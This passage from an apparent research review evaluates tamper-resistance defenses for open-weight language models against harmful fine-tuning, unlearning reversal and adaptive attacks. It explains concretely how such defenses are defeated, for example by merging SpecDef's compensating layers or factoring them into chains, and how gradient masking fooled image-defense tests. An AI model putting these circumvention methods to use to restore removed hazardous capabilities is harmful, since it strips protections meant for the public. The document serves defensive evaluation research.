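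ĝ = (1/q) Σᵢ [L(θ + μuᵢ) − L(θ − μuᵢ)] / (2μ) · uᵢ

Here the uᵢ are q random directions and μ is a small distance. On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average loss over nearby weights. Lang and colleagues argue that minimizing the smoothed loss favors weights that can change slightly without undoing the forgetting. They also tested a hybrid that alternates between Adam and the zeroth-order method, ending with the latter.

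One experiment used NPO to unlearn the Harry Potter books and then applied a relearning attack. The scores are percentages. HellaSwag is a general test in which the model chooses among four endings, so guessing gives 25%.

| Defender's optimizer | Book knowledge before attack | Book knowledge after attack | Retained knowledge before attack | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 59.4 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.0 |
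| Adam | 0 | 34.8 | 53.7 | 31.0 |
| Sign of the gradient (signSGD) | 0 | 20.6 | 44.5 | 35.8 |
| SAM | 0 | 22.5 | 35.2 | 29.7 |
| Zeroth-order | 23.9 | 16.4 | 36.6 | 44.7 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The attack lowered the original model's score to 36.8, so the model unlearned with Adam recovered almost everything it could. The hybrid recovered nothing, but its HellaSwag score was close to chance, and it scored 23.5% on a science test where the original scored 37.3%. Some of its resistance may therefore come from general damage to the model. The model unlearned with the zeroth-order method kept more general ability and recovered less than the Adam model, but it had forgotten less to begin with.

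Results on WMDP were less extreme. The hybrid again resisted relearning from 40 forgotten examples better than Adam and SAM did, and the zeroth-order method did best in the longest attacks. With RMU, the hybrid averaged 48.9 on three general tests, compared with 53.4 for Adam. With NPO, the hybrid averaged 35.9 and Adam 33.1, both far below the original model's 53.3.

Sophia and Adam also did worse than the simpler methods when Lang and colleagues stored the unlearned weights in four bits each, a kind of compression that can bring back forgotten text without any training. Lang and colleagues suggest that sign-based methods resist this because they map slightly different weights to the same value. But those methods simplify the updates and leave the weights at full precision, so this doesn't explain the result.

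The evidence that the zeroth-order method reaches a different region comes from averaging pairs of unlearned models in varying proportions. Mixtures of an Adam model and a sign-based model behaved like the two originals, while mixtures of an Adam model and a zeroth-order model did not. This suggests a barrier between the two solutions, but it does not show that the new region is harder for an attacker to leave. On WMDP, the gradient-based methods ran for 150 steps, while the zeroth-order and hybrid methods ran for 400 and could use higher learning rates. A comparison with equal training budgets would show how much of the gain came from the optimizer.

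SAM, the more common way to find weights that stay robust under small changes, has had mixed results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that adding it to unlearning reduced recovery slightly but inconsistently, often while lowering general ability. NPO-SAM's mostly small lead over plain NPO in the AdamW sweep fits that finding.

Lang and colleagues did not test Muon or Shampoo as the defender's optimizer. They varied the data and the length of the relearning attacks but report no comparison of attackers' optimizers, so it is unknown whether the hybrid would keep its advantage if an attacker switched optimizers.

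## A defense aimed at every optimizer, and its limits

Most defenses for language models are trained with a special loss, and nobody knows in advance which optimizers they will resist. Rosati and colleagues also designed a defense that needs no training, called SpecDef (short for spectral deformation). It rewrites a few weight matrices so that the model gives the same outputs as before but its loss becomes extremely steep in some directions. An attacker then has to lower the learning rate to avoid divergence, ideally so far that the model no longer learns anything. Rosati and colleagues argue that this slows every gradient-based optimizer, including those that use curvature.

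Such weights are difficult to reach by training. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes an attempt that used a penalty favoring models that are hard to fine-tune. No run produced a model that was very hard to fine-tune and still behaved like the original, although simple rescalings of the weights show that such models exist. SpecDef constructs one directly by rescaling.

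### Steeper weights with the same outputs

For each matrix W that the developer wants to change, SpecDef has three steps:

1. Decompose the matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values on its diagonal.
2. Multiply the k largest singular values by a factor α. Call the new diagonal matrix Σ̃ and replace W with W′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ.
3. Insert a new linear layer C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ directly after W′ to cancel the change.

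Since CW′ = W, the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. For example, take k = 1, α = 10,000 and

W = [ 2  0 ]
  [ 0  1 ]

The method gives

W′ = [ 20,000  0 ]  C = [ 0.0001  0 ]
   [ 0    1 ]    [ 0    1 ]

W′ turns the input (1, 1) into (20,000, 1), and C turns that into (2, 1), which is what W alone would have produced.

The two matrices are harder to train than W. If an Adam step changes the top left entry of C by 0.000001, the first output changes by 0.02, whereas the same step on W would change it by 0.000001. With half the squared error as the loss, the curvature along that entry of C is 20,000², or 4 × 10⁸, so plain gradient descent on it diverges unless the learning rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁹. The curvature along the top left entry of W′ is only 10⁻⁸, because C shrinks the first output of W′, so no single learning rate suits both matrices.

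In their main tests on language models, Rosati and colleagues multiplied the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices. The procedure takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss. Treating every layer would roughly double the size of the model, because the procedure inserts extra layers.

### From one layer to the whole Hessian

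A theorem connects the singular values of a single matrix to the curvature of the whole network. It considers a block of the Hessian, meaning the second derivatives that pair the parameters of one layer with those of another. Suppose such a block has the form FW′G, where F and G depend on the data and the other layers. Then the largest singular value of the Hessian satisfies

σ₁(H) ≥ σᵣ(F) · σ₁(W′) · σₛ(G) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

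for any choice of r and s. The angle φ₂ measures how well the direction that W′ stretches most lines up with the s strongest directions of G, and φ₁ does the same for the product W′G and the r strongest directions of F. If the directions coincide, the cosines are 1 and the Hessian's largest singular value grows at least in proportion to that of W′. If they are perpendicular, a cosine is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The developer does not control F and G, but can stretch more singular values or more layers to improve the chance that some of them line up.

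Rosati and colleagues checked the bound on small random networks with three layers. With the largest singular value of W′ set to 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true value for the Hessian averaged 580. Each cosine averaged about 0.5, so partial alignment was enough. The theorem covers the curvature of the network's output. The loss adds another term, which grows with α² instead of α in the 2×2 example.

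The proof that SpecDef raises the curvature uses the block that pairs the first layer with the last. In that block, W′ and C are adjacent and multiply to W, so α cancels. The numerical check uses the block that pairs the first layer with C, where α does not cancel. The curvature therefore does rise, but only in blocks that involve W′ or C. An attacker who keeps both matrices fixed and trains everything else faces exactly the original loss and curvature. Five matrices are a small fraction of the 224 large ones in Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers.

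The evidence that steepness slows training also needs careful interpretation. Rosati and colleagues found that small networks needed more training iterations as their singular values grew. But they set the learning rate to 0.1/σ₁(H), so the rate fell as the curvature rose, and part of the slowdown came from that choice.

### AdamW on language models

The main test used Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning with ELM. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning with AdamW raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy to 60% in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run diverged at all five learning rates, usually by the first measurement at step 10, and accuracy stayed near 20%. The same happened at α = 2,500, though some runs took longer. At α = 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, runs averaged 176 steps with a standard deviation of 288, which is consistent with two runs ending at step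 10 and one lasting all 510 steps without reaching the target.

Even with α at one billion, scores on MMLU and three other general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

The defense was less reliable against training on harmful answers. With α = 10,000, at least one of the three runs diverged at every learning rate, but at the four lowest rates at least one run did not diverge and reached the BeaverTails target within about 20 steps. The undefended model needed 293 steps at the lowest rate. At α = 1 million, every run diverged. In a repeat with other randomly chosen matrices, α = 10,000 made every run diverge, so the result depends on which matrices the developer picks. The choice also mattered in tests on single matrices. Stretching an attention layer's value or output matrix gave strong resistance at every depth tested, while stretching one of the feed-forward matrices worked only near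 the start of the network.

A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, just as sharpening the loss undid earlier defenses. The clearest case was a model that already had RepNoise. At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise alone kept harmful replies at about 10% for 2,597 steps. After SpecDef was added with α = 1,000, the attack reached its target in 40 steps and no run diverged.

### Learning rates below the usual range

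Rosati and colleagues chose the range of learning rates using undefended models, which learned nothing useful in 510 steps at rates below 10⁻⁶. This is a reasonable lower limit for those models, but SpecDef magnifies the effect of each step. In the 2×2 example, a step of 10⁻¹⁰ on C changes the output about as much as a step of 10⁻⁶ on W did. An attacker who knows about the defense would therefore try lower rates, which the tests on Llama did not include.

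They did search lower rates on Stable Diffusion, where the attacker used LoRA to restore Van Gogh's style after it had been erased. The table gives the SGR in percent on one of their three similarity measures. A score near or below zero means no protection, and a model that produces only black images scores 77. SpecDef covered all 48 of the model's cross-attention matrices.

| Attacker's learning rate | IMMA | SpecDef, α = 10,000 | SpecDef, α = 100,000 | SpecDef, α = 1 million |
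|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | −6 | 69 | 77 | 77 |
| 10⁻⁴ (default) | 7 | 44 | 44 | 77 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 61 | 33 | 40 | 77 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 52 | −8 | 34 | 50 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 55 | −9 | −2 | 39 |

IMMA failed at high learning rates, while SpecDef failed at low ones. The undefended model seems to have trained at the default rate throughout, so IMMA's high scores at low rates may only mean that the attacker trained too little. SpecDef's low scores are stronger evidence, because with α = 10,000 the defended model relearned the style at a rate of 10⁻⁷ at least as well as the undefended model did at 10⁻⁴. Raising α to 100,000 moved the point of failure from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, and at α = 1 million the defense held at every rate tested. A developer can keep raising α, and an attacker can respond by lowering the learning rate until rounding erases the updates.

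SpecDef's results also depended on how many matrices it covered. In the test on relearning nudity, applying it to all 48 matrices with α = 10,000 reduced detections to zero, although a model that outputs only black images would also score zero. Applying it to a single matrix with the same α left 313 detections, compared with 311 with no protection. With α = 100 on five matrices, there were 420 detections, more than the 346 from the original Stable Diffusion before any erasure.

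### Muon, Sophia and AdaHessian

Sophia and AdaHessian had undone most of the earlier defenses on Llama. Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on the ELM model against both optimizers and Muon, using three learning rates for each. The step counts below are averages at the best learning rate.

| Optimizer | No SpecDef | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 | α = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 316 steps | 140 steps | some runs diverged at the lowest rate, all at the others | all diverged |
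| Sophia | 36 steps | all diverged | – | – |
| AdaHessian | 60 steps | some runs diverged at the lowest rate, all at the others | all diverged | – |

At α = 1,000, Muon reached the target in fewer than half the steps it needed on the undefended model. The effect was larger at its two lower learning rates. No undefended run at those rates reached 60% within 765 steps, but the averages and spreads for the defended model suggest that two out of three runs at each rate did, after roughly 120 steps at one and 75 at the other.

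Muon's lead over the other optimizers may not come from how it handles curvature. At the same nominal learning rate, standard Muon changes the weights of a large matrix far less than Adam does, so its runs may have been the only ones in the comparison with steps small enough for a model with α = 1,000. Sophia and AdaHessian might also do better at lower learning rates, since both were tested against SpecDef at rates that suited the model before SpecDef changed it.

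Rosati and colleagues explain Muon's failure at high α with a published convergence guarantee that weakens as the largest curvature grows. The guarantee is again only an upper limit on the number of steps needed to converge, so it is consistent with a slowdown but doesn't prove one. The divergence in the experiments is stronger evidence.

### Six optimizers on two spirals

Exact second-order methods require too much compute for Llama, so Rosati and colleagues tested them on a toy problem. They trained a three-layer network with eight units per hidden layer to classify points from two interlocking spirals, using 200 points and 1,000 passes over the data. They tuned each optimizer both before and after applying SpecDef.

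Three of the methods are new here. KFAC approximates each layer's curvature separately as a product of two small matrices. The natural gradient measures how much a change in the parameters alters the network's predictions and scales its steps accordingly. Cubic Newton adds a penalty on the cube of the step length, which discourages long steps where the quadratic approximation is poor. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

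| Optimizer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Best learning rate before | Best learning rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFAC | 0.835 | 0.616 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Adam | 0.806 | 0.648 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ |
| AdaHessian | 0.795 | 0.648 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Cubic Newton | 0.748 | 0.642 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Newton | 0.625 | 0.621 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| Natural gradient | 0.624 | 0.589 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ |

For the four optimizers that worked before the defense was applied, SpecDef removed between 43% (Cubic Newton) and 65% (KFAC) of the advantage over guessing. Adam's result is the most convincing, because the search covered learning rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹ and the best, 10⁻⁷, was well inside that range. At that rate, a thousand updates move a weight by at most about 0.0001, which may suit the stretched layers but barely changes the ordinary ones.

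Newton's method is a weak test of the defense, because it did badly from the start and lost less than half a point. Its settings probably held it back. Textbook Newton has a learning rate of 1 and no damping, but the search allowed rates only up to 0.01 and damping no lower than 0.1. The best values before SpecDef were those two limits for both Newton and the natural gradient, so a wider search might have found better ones. With those settings, each step removes only about 0.01% of the error along a direction with curvature 0.001, and 1,000 steps remove less than a tenth of it.

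The deformation may also have been weaker in testing than in tuning. Rosati and colleagues describe α = 10,000 as the default for the toy problem but tuned the optimizers at α = 100,000. If the accuracies in the table come from the default, every optimizer ran with settings tuned for a steeper loss.

In the full Hessian, most directions stayed fairly flat after SpecDef, but a few became extremely curved, some upward and some downward. The largest entries were off the diagonal, in blocks that pair different layers. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only the diagonal, and KFAC treats each layer separately, so all three miss this part of the curvature.

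### Does the multiplier slow exact Newton steps?

Rosati and colleagues also argue that SpecDef can slow even exact Newton steps, because the standard guarantee for Newton's method depends on how fast the Hessian changes, and stretching the weights often makes the Hessian change faster. But SpecDef is an invertible linear change of variables, which doesn't affect exact Newton's method.

This is easiest to see when the attacker keeps C fixed and trains W′. The network depends on W′ only through W = CW′, an invertible linear function of W′, so each Newton step on W′ produces the same W as a Newton step on the original matrix would have.

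Under exact Newton, α still has no effect when both matrices are trained. Let R be the inverse of C's initial value, so W′ starts as RW. Define Ĉ = CR and Ŵ = R⁻¹W′. Ĉ starts as the identity matrix and Ŵ starts as W. Their product is always CW′, and each is a linear function of one trained matrix. Exact Newton on C and W′ therefore follows the same path as exact Newton on the original model with an identity layer inserted, whatever the value of α.

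A case with two numbers confirms it. Let the loss be ½(cw − 1)², where w stands for the stretched weight and c for the compensating one, and write p for their product. Working out the Newton step shows that it multiplies both c and w by

2p / (3p − 1)

which depends only on the product. If p starts at 2, it moves to 1.28, 1.04 and 1.001 in three steps. That is true for w = 2 and c = 1, and equally for w = 20,000 and c = 0.0001, where gradient descent would need a learning rate below about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

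The resistance in the experiments must therefore come from differences between practical methods and exact Newton. Diagonal and layer-by-layer approximations miss part of the curvature. Damping makes the steps depend on the scale of the parameters again. The extra layer makes damping hard to avoid, because doubling c and halving w leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian at the minimum has a direction with no curvature and cannot be inverted. Rounding is another obstacle. In the 2×2 example, the curvatures of 4 × 10⁸ and 10⁻⁸ differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, which is about the limit of double-precision arithmetic. These problems hinder an attacker, but better numerical methods could reduce them.

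Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that stretching the weights allows the Hessian to change faster but does not force it to, and they call the theoretical guarantee "permissive".

### Splitting a large matrix into smaller factors

Two further theorems concern an attacker who knows that the developer has inflated the curvature. According to one, a developer can increase the largest curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. Input data, such as pixel values and word representations, are bounded in size. Common activation functions, the nonlinear functions between layers, have slopes of about 1 at most and bounded second derivatives. Inputs and activation functions can therefore each raise the curvature only by a limited factor. The theorem does not cover unusual architectures that fall outside these assumptions, or defenses that slow training without making the loss steeper.

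The other theorem gives a way to shrink large singular values. Suppose M is the largest singular value in any of n layers. An attacker can replace each layer with a chain of k linear layers whose product is the same matrix, and bring the largest singular value down to

M^(1/k)

at a cost of at most (k − 1)n extra layers. With two factors, the attacker splits M into r and M/r, and the larger of the two is smallest when both equal √M. A singular value of one million becomes 1,000 with two factors and 100 with three.

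Three factors of 100 still multiply to a million, and the layer after them receives the same large inputs as before. The theorem limits each matrix in the chain but does not by itself prove that training recovers, so the experiments have to show that. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to one layer of the ELM model, added layers as described and attacked at a fixed learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵:

| Layers added | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
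|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| 1 | 130 steps | diverged | diverged |
| 2 | 80 steps | 100 steps | diverged |
| 3 | 30 steps | 30 steps | 30 steps |

Training worked whenever each factor's share of the multiplier α was about 316 or less and diverged whenever it was 1,000 or more. The number of layers the attacker must add therefore grows only with the logarithm of α. Raising α 10,000-fold, from 100,000 to one billion, requires just two more layers.

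Undoing the defense takes more computing resources when the developer treats every layer, because moderately large singular values then multiply from one layer to the next. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2, the chat model with 360 million parameters. SpecDef itself increased the parameter count to 876 million. Undoing the defense took about four times that many parameters for α = 100,000, six times for 1 million and ten times for 10 million. The only total they give, 4.99 billion, is 5.7 times 876 million, so the tenfold figure may be too high. Memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An attacker could handle this on a single good graphics card.

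### Merging the layers back together

The attacker faces all of these difficulties only if W′ and C stay in place. The model applies no operation between the two matrices, so the attacker can multiply them and put the product CW′ = W back into the model. This removes the defense completely and makes the model smaller. It takes one matrix multiplication per treated layer, which a modern processor finishes in well under a second. Numerical precision is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the model's benchmark scores would have changed if the product were inaccurate.

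Rosati and colleagues concede this in a remark on implementation, saying that SpecDef is not secure because an adversary may combine the compensated layers. They did not try to disguise the change, since they regard splitting into factors as an attack that works in general. But they also think attacks that need fewer resources than splitting are unlikely. For SpecDef as they built it, combining the layers needs far fewer resources, so the four- to tenfold growth in parameters does not measure the resources an attacker would need.

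A developer could try to prevent merging by placing the compensation on the far side of an activation function. Rosati and colleagues' theorem permits this for functions that scale with their input, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. But that property is not enough when the compensation mixes several units. For example, suppose R is the matrix with rows (50.5, 49.5) and (49.5, 50.5). R leaves the vector (1, −1) unchanged, and ReLU then gives (1, 0). Applying ReLU first also gives (1, 0), but R then turns it into (50.5, 49.5). The outputs stay the same only if the developer stretches each unit separately by a positive factor, which an attacker can also detect and reverse. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* calls a defense that enlarges one layer and shrinks its neighbor "trivially broken", because anyone can compare the sizes of the layers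 and rebalance them.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proposes a definition of certified resistance that accounts for such moves. A certificate must hold for every attack in a stated family, which may include preprocessing that preserves the model's function, such as merging. If the family includes merging, no choice of α gives a SpecDef model a longer certified resistance than the same model had before the defense.

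### A lock on all training

SpecDef makes the loss steep for every task, so it blocks harmless fine-tuning along with harmful fine-tuning. Immunization, by contrast, is supposed to leave other tasks trainable. An earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, presents the method as a lock on training for any downstream task. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work could build on the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues to stretch only the singular directions that a harmful task uses. Until such a method exists, a developer who wants customers to fine-tune a locked model would have to tell them how to unlock it, and an attacker could follow the same instructions.

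Rosati and colleagues judge the method separately for what they call the safety and security regimes. In the safety regime, a lock can keep someone from accidentally weakening a model's refusals, or from teaching the model to exploit flaws in its rewards. A developer might also adopt one to show responsibility or avoid liability. In the security regime, which covers deliberate attacks, they claim only that such a defense deters attackers with little skill or few resources, and say it would not stop a state that is developing weapons. They consider two alternatives more promising: hardware checks, and encryption that would let people run a model without reading its weights.

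Even for preventing accidents, SpecDef makes sense only for models that people are meant to run as they are, because it protects users by making the whole fine-tuning run fail.

The workshop paper compares such locks to digital rights management, the technical locks on films and music, and to the laws that can make breaking those locks illegal even when it is technically easy. A similar rule for models might deter companies from breaking a lock, but it would do little to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

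## Attacks designed around the defense

Merging SpecDef's added layers back together is a defense-aware attack because it works only for someone who knows what the developer changed. Researchers have studied such attacks for longer on image classifiers, where several defenses passed their developers' tests but failed once somebody changed the attacker's loss or how the attack computed gradients.

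An adversarial example is an image with a change so slight that people may not notice it, but which makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The attacker leaves the network's weights alone and runs gradient descent on the pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimize

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where x is the image, δ is the change to its pixels, and c balances the two terms. The loss f falls to zero once the network gives the answer that the attacker wants. A defense is robust if no small δ works. But an attack can also fail when a suitable δ exists, because the gradients don't lead the optimizer to it. Researchers call this gradient masking.

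### Gradients that rounded to zero

Defensive distillation was an early case. A classifier's last step, the softmax function, turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the z's are the logits. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, labels the training images with its probabilities, and trains a second network of the same shape on those labels. The second network trains at the same high temperature but runs at T = 1. In its developers' tests, this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

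Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to rounding. Training at T = 100 makes the logits about 100 times larger, because the softmax divides them by 100. At T = 1, the probabilities are then almost exactly 0 or 1. With two classes, the slope of a probability p in its own logit is p(1 − p). That slope is about 0.00005 when the right class leads by 10, but about 10⁻⁴³⁴ when it leads by 1,000, which is far below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can store. The gradient therefore rounds to zero, and the attack leaves the input unchanged.

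Carlini and Wagner computed the loss from the logits instead of the probabilities, and their attacks then succeeded on every image. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax was enough to fix one of the older attacks. In their earlier paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), an attack with a similar rescaling and two other small changes had succeeded on 96.4% of images. Distillation did have a small effect, since the logit-based attacks had to change handwritten digits about 25% more on average, and CIFAR-10 images about 80% more, than on ordinary networks.

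In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the attacker's choice of loss mattered more than the optimizer. Plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam found equally good adversarial examples, although Adam found them much faster. The quality of the results differed by a factor of three across seven losses, and the worst was cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly recommended.

### Seven defenses out of nine

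In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the limits set in each defense's paper. The table shows the three problems they found and how they got around each one.

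| Problem with the gradient | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong | A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding | Use a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient |
| Random | The defense alters the image or the network at random | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding | A very long chain of computations | Change variables, as whitening does for uneven features |

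Thermometer encoding shows the first problem. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% by using a smooth approximation of the encoding. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy against changes of the same size, so the encoding had made the network weaker.

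Another team defended a classifier by resizing and padding each image at random. They tested attacks on a few fixed patterns and relied on their judgment that attacking all the patterns was computationally impossible. That judgment was wrong, because an attack that averaged gradients over the random patterns reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

### Results that depend on the test

Logit pairing is a family of defenses from 2018 that train a classifier to produce similar logits for related images or to keep its logits small. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the version that pairs each image with an adversarial copy in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). The network classified 0.6% of images correctly under the kind of attack the defense's developers had considered.

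Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that two versions of logit pairing that need less compute only made the attacker's optimization harder. They think the adversarial version may add some robustness, though much less than its developers had reported. Their standard attack was projected gradient descent, which steps along the gradient and then pulls the image back within the permitted distance. They warn that its settings, including the step size and number of steps, can lead a tester to the wrong conclusion. Learning-rate sweeps expose the same dependence on attack settings in tests of fine-tuning defenses.

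Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack that cannot see the gradients works better than one that can.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still sometimes fails.
- Random changes fool the network where gradient-based attacks do not.
- Permitting a larger change does not raise the success rate.

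The sign about unlimited changes has a counterpart in fine-tuning. Momentum made no progress on the SOPHON model but did far better on a network trained from scratch, and an attacker could always replace the protected weights with random ones. The failed attack therefore shows that the optimizer got stuck, but it doesn't show what an attacker with those images could achieve.

A defense that shows none of these signs may still be masking gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticize treating the five signs as a sufficient test, particularly for defenses that add random noise.

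Trying one defense-aware attack is not enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose developers had already tried such attacks. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the paper concludes that this kind of testing cannot be automated. A search over training settings is therefore limited. TamperBench's 40 trials per attack would reveal a defense that fails at some learning rates, but no search over learning rates and batch sizes would reveal that SpecDef's layers can be multiplied together.

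Language models have since gone through a similar cycle. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that defenses against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, often look strong against a fixed set of attacks but fail when attackers adjust their search to the defense. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), among other work.

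### Where the comparison with fine-tuning breaks down

Testers of defenses against altered images and against fine-tuning have mistaken failed optimization for robustness. But an attacker who alters an image may change it only slightly, often by no more than 8 of 256 brightness levels per pixel. Within that limit there may be no change that fools the network, so a defense can succeed outright. Someone who downloads a model can change its weights by any amount, and weights that perform the harmful task certainly exist, so a defender can only increase the computation or data needed to reach them.

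The limit on how far an attack can change an image may also explain why adversarial training has worked better for images than simulated attacks have for fine-tuning. Every attack the defender has to consider produces an image close to the original, so a short simulated attack can cover much of what a real one could do. Even so, Athalye and colleagues note that training against attacks bounded under one measure of distance gives limited protection against attacks bounded under another.

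A second difference concerns computing time. Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing an attacker down adds no robustness: if two defenses are otherwise equal, one that takes ten seconds to break is no better than one that takes one second. By that standard, most fine-tuning defenses would be worthless, since they work by delaying the attacker. Delay has some value when it makes an attack need more computing than the attacker can obtain, but the increase has to be large. Zloczower and colleagues cite guidelines from 2019, according to which few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

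The optimizer also matters more in fine-tuning than it did for images because computing time is important. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks until they converged, for up to 10,000 iterations, and considered the choice of optimizer far less important than using many steps. A slow optimizer adds at most a few minutes to an image attack, but when a test of a fine-tuning defense stops after 500 steps, it can determine the result, as SGD may have in the tests of TAR.

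An attack on an image leaves the classifier unchanged, but fine-tuning can ruin a model's general ability, so an attacker has reason to make preserving that ability part of the training objective.

### Training for harm and general ability together

In *One Step to the Side* (May 2026), Zloczower and colleagues tested such an objective against six of the fifteen defenses they surveyed: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and NPO-SAM. Vaccine and VAA train a model to keep its refusals when its activations or weights shift, and Booster penalizes the progress that a simulated harmful step makes. When the attacker's objective also rewarded general ability, the share of harmful replies rose by 20 to 74 percentage points on all six.

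Those numbers do not show how much the new objective contributed. Zloczower and colleagues also ran the attacks from the defenses' original papers, using the same test questions. The table shows how many percentage points those ordinary attacks added to the share of harmful replies.

| Defense | Llama 2, 7B | Qwen3, 8B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRAP | 2.9 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| Vaccine | −0.2 | 2.5 | 63.6 |
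| Booster | 15.7 | 10.2 | 34.0 |
| VAA | 56.5 | 43.9 | 68.4 |
| SDD | 57.0 | 68.9 | 78.5 |

VAA and SDD had already failed on all three models, and Vaccine had failed on one. The new objective could have made the difference between holding and failing only for CTRAP, for Vaccine on the other two models, and perhaps for Booster. Even in those cases the comparison is imprecise, because the attacks also used different amounts of harmful data. A controlled test would use the same harmful examples and the same number of training steps, with and without the reward for general ability.

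SDD also failed as a self-destruction defense. The ordinary attack changed average scores on four general benchmarks by less than two percentage points on every model, so the attacker had no need to circumvent the self-destruction mechanism.

The sixth defense, the NPO-SAM model, was a poor fit for this test. Its developers had trained it to forget hazardous biology, but the test counted harmful replies of every kind. The ordinary attack raised that measure by 68 points and the model's HellaSwag score by 47 points. The model must therefore have been answering badly before the attack, and it probably seemed safe partly because it couldn't answer well.

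In one comparison, the new objective may have helped with the harmful task itself. Zloczower and colleagues attacked the same Vaccine model twice. The harmful loss was 1.93 after training for harm alone and 1.74 after training for both goals, which means the typical probability of the next correct token rose from about 14.5% to 17.6%. The measurement comes from one small batch on one model, and if the harmless examples were added to the harmful ones, the second attack also took more steps.

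Zloczower and colleagues also tried a harmful-only attack with a learning-rate schedule meant to move the weights out of the region a defense protects. It succeeded against SDD without any reward for general ability. But the ordinary attacks also succeeded against SDD, by 57 to 79 points, so this result does not show that the schedule was responsible.

### Training for longer

*A Few Steps Further* repeats the survey but drops the special objective. The attacker keeps training on harmful examples alone, and the researchers measure the model at 21 points. They test the same six methods on four models at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. NPO-SAM targets harmful answers in general this time, which makes the comparison fairer. A different automatic judge scores the replies from 0 to 1.

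All 72 models ended up more harmful than they were at release, by 0.37 on average. This is weak evidence that the defenses failed, because the smallest rise was only 0.02 and training on harmful answers would be expected to have some effect. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is a better test. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made practically no difference, with the six defended models finishing between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

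VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with harmfulness never rising above 0.07. But Zephyr's general ability with VAA was only 0.43 before the attack, compared with 0.66 for the undefended model. On Qwen3, VAA behaved more like a self-destruction defense. Harmfulness peaked at 0.36 and fell back to 0.24, while general ability dropped from 0.46 to 0.26. CTRAP is designed as a self-destruction defense, but on Zephyr the attack raised harmfulness from 0.03 to 0.52 and lowered general ability only from 0.57 to 0.50.

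Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between defenses mean little. The researchers also used their own implementations of the defenses, with some changes to fit new models.

### A protected region and what lies outside it

Zloczower and colleagues attribute these failures to what the defenses protect. A developer can train a model to resist a bounded change to its weights or a simulated attack of a certain length, or can train it so that, at the released weights, progress on a harmful task comes with a loss of ability. An attacker doesn't have to stay within these conditions, and once training has moved the weights far enough, the property the developer trained for may no longer hold.

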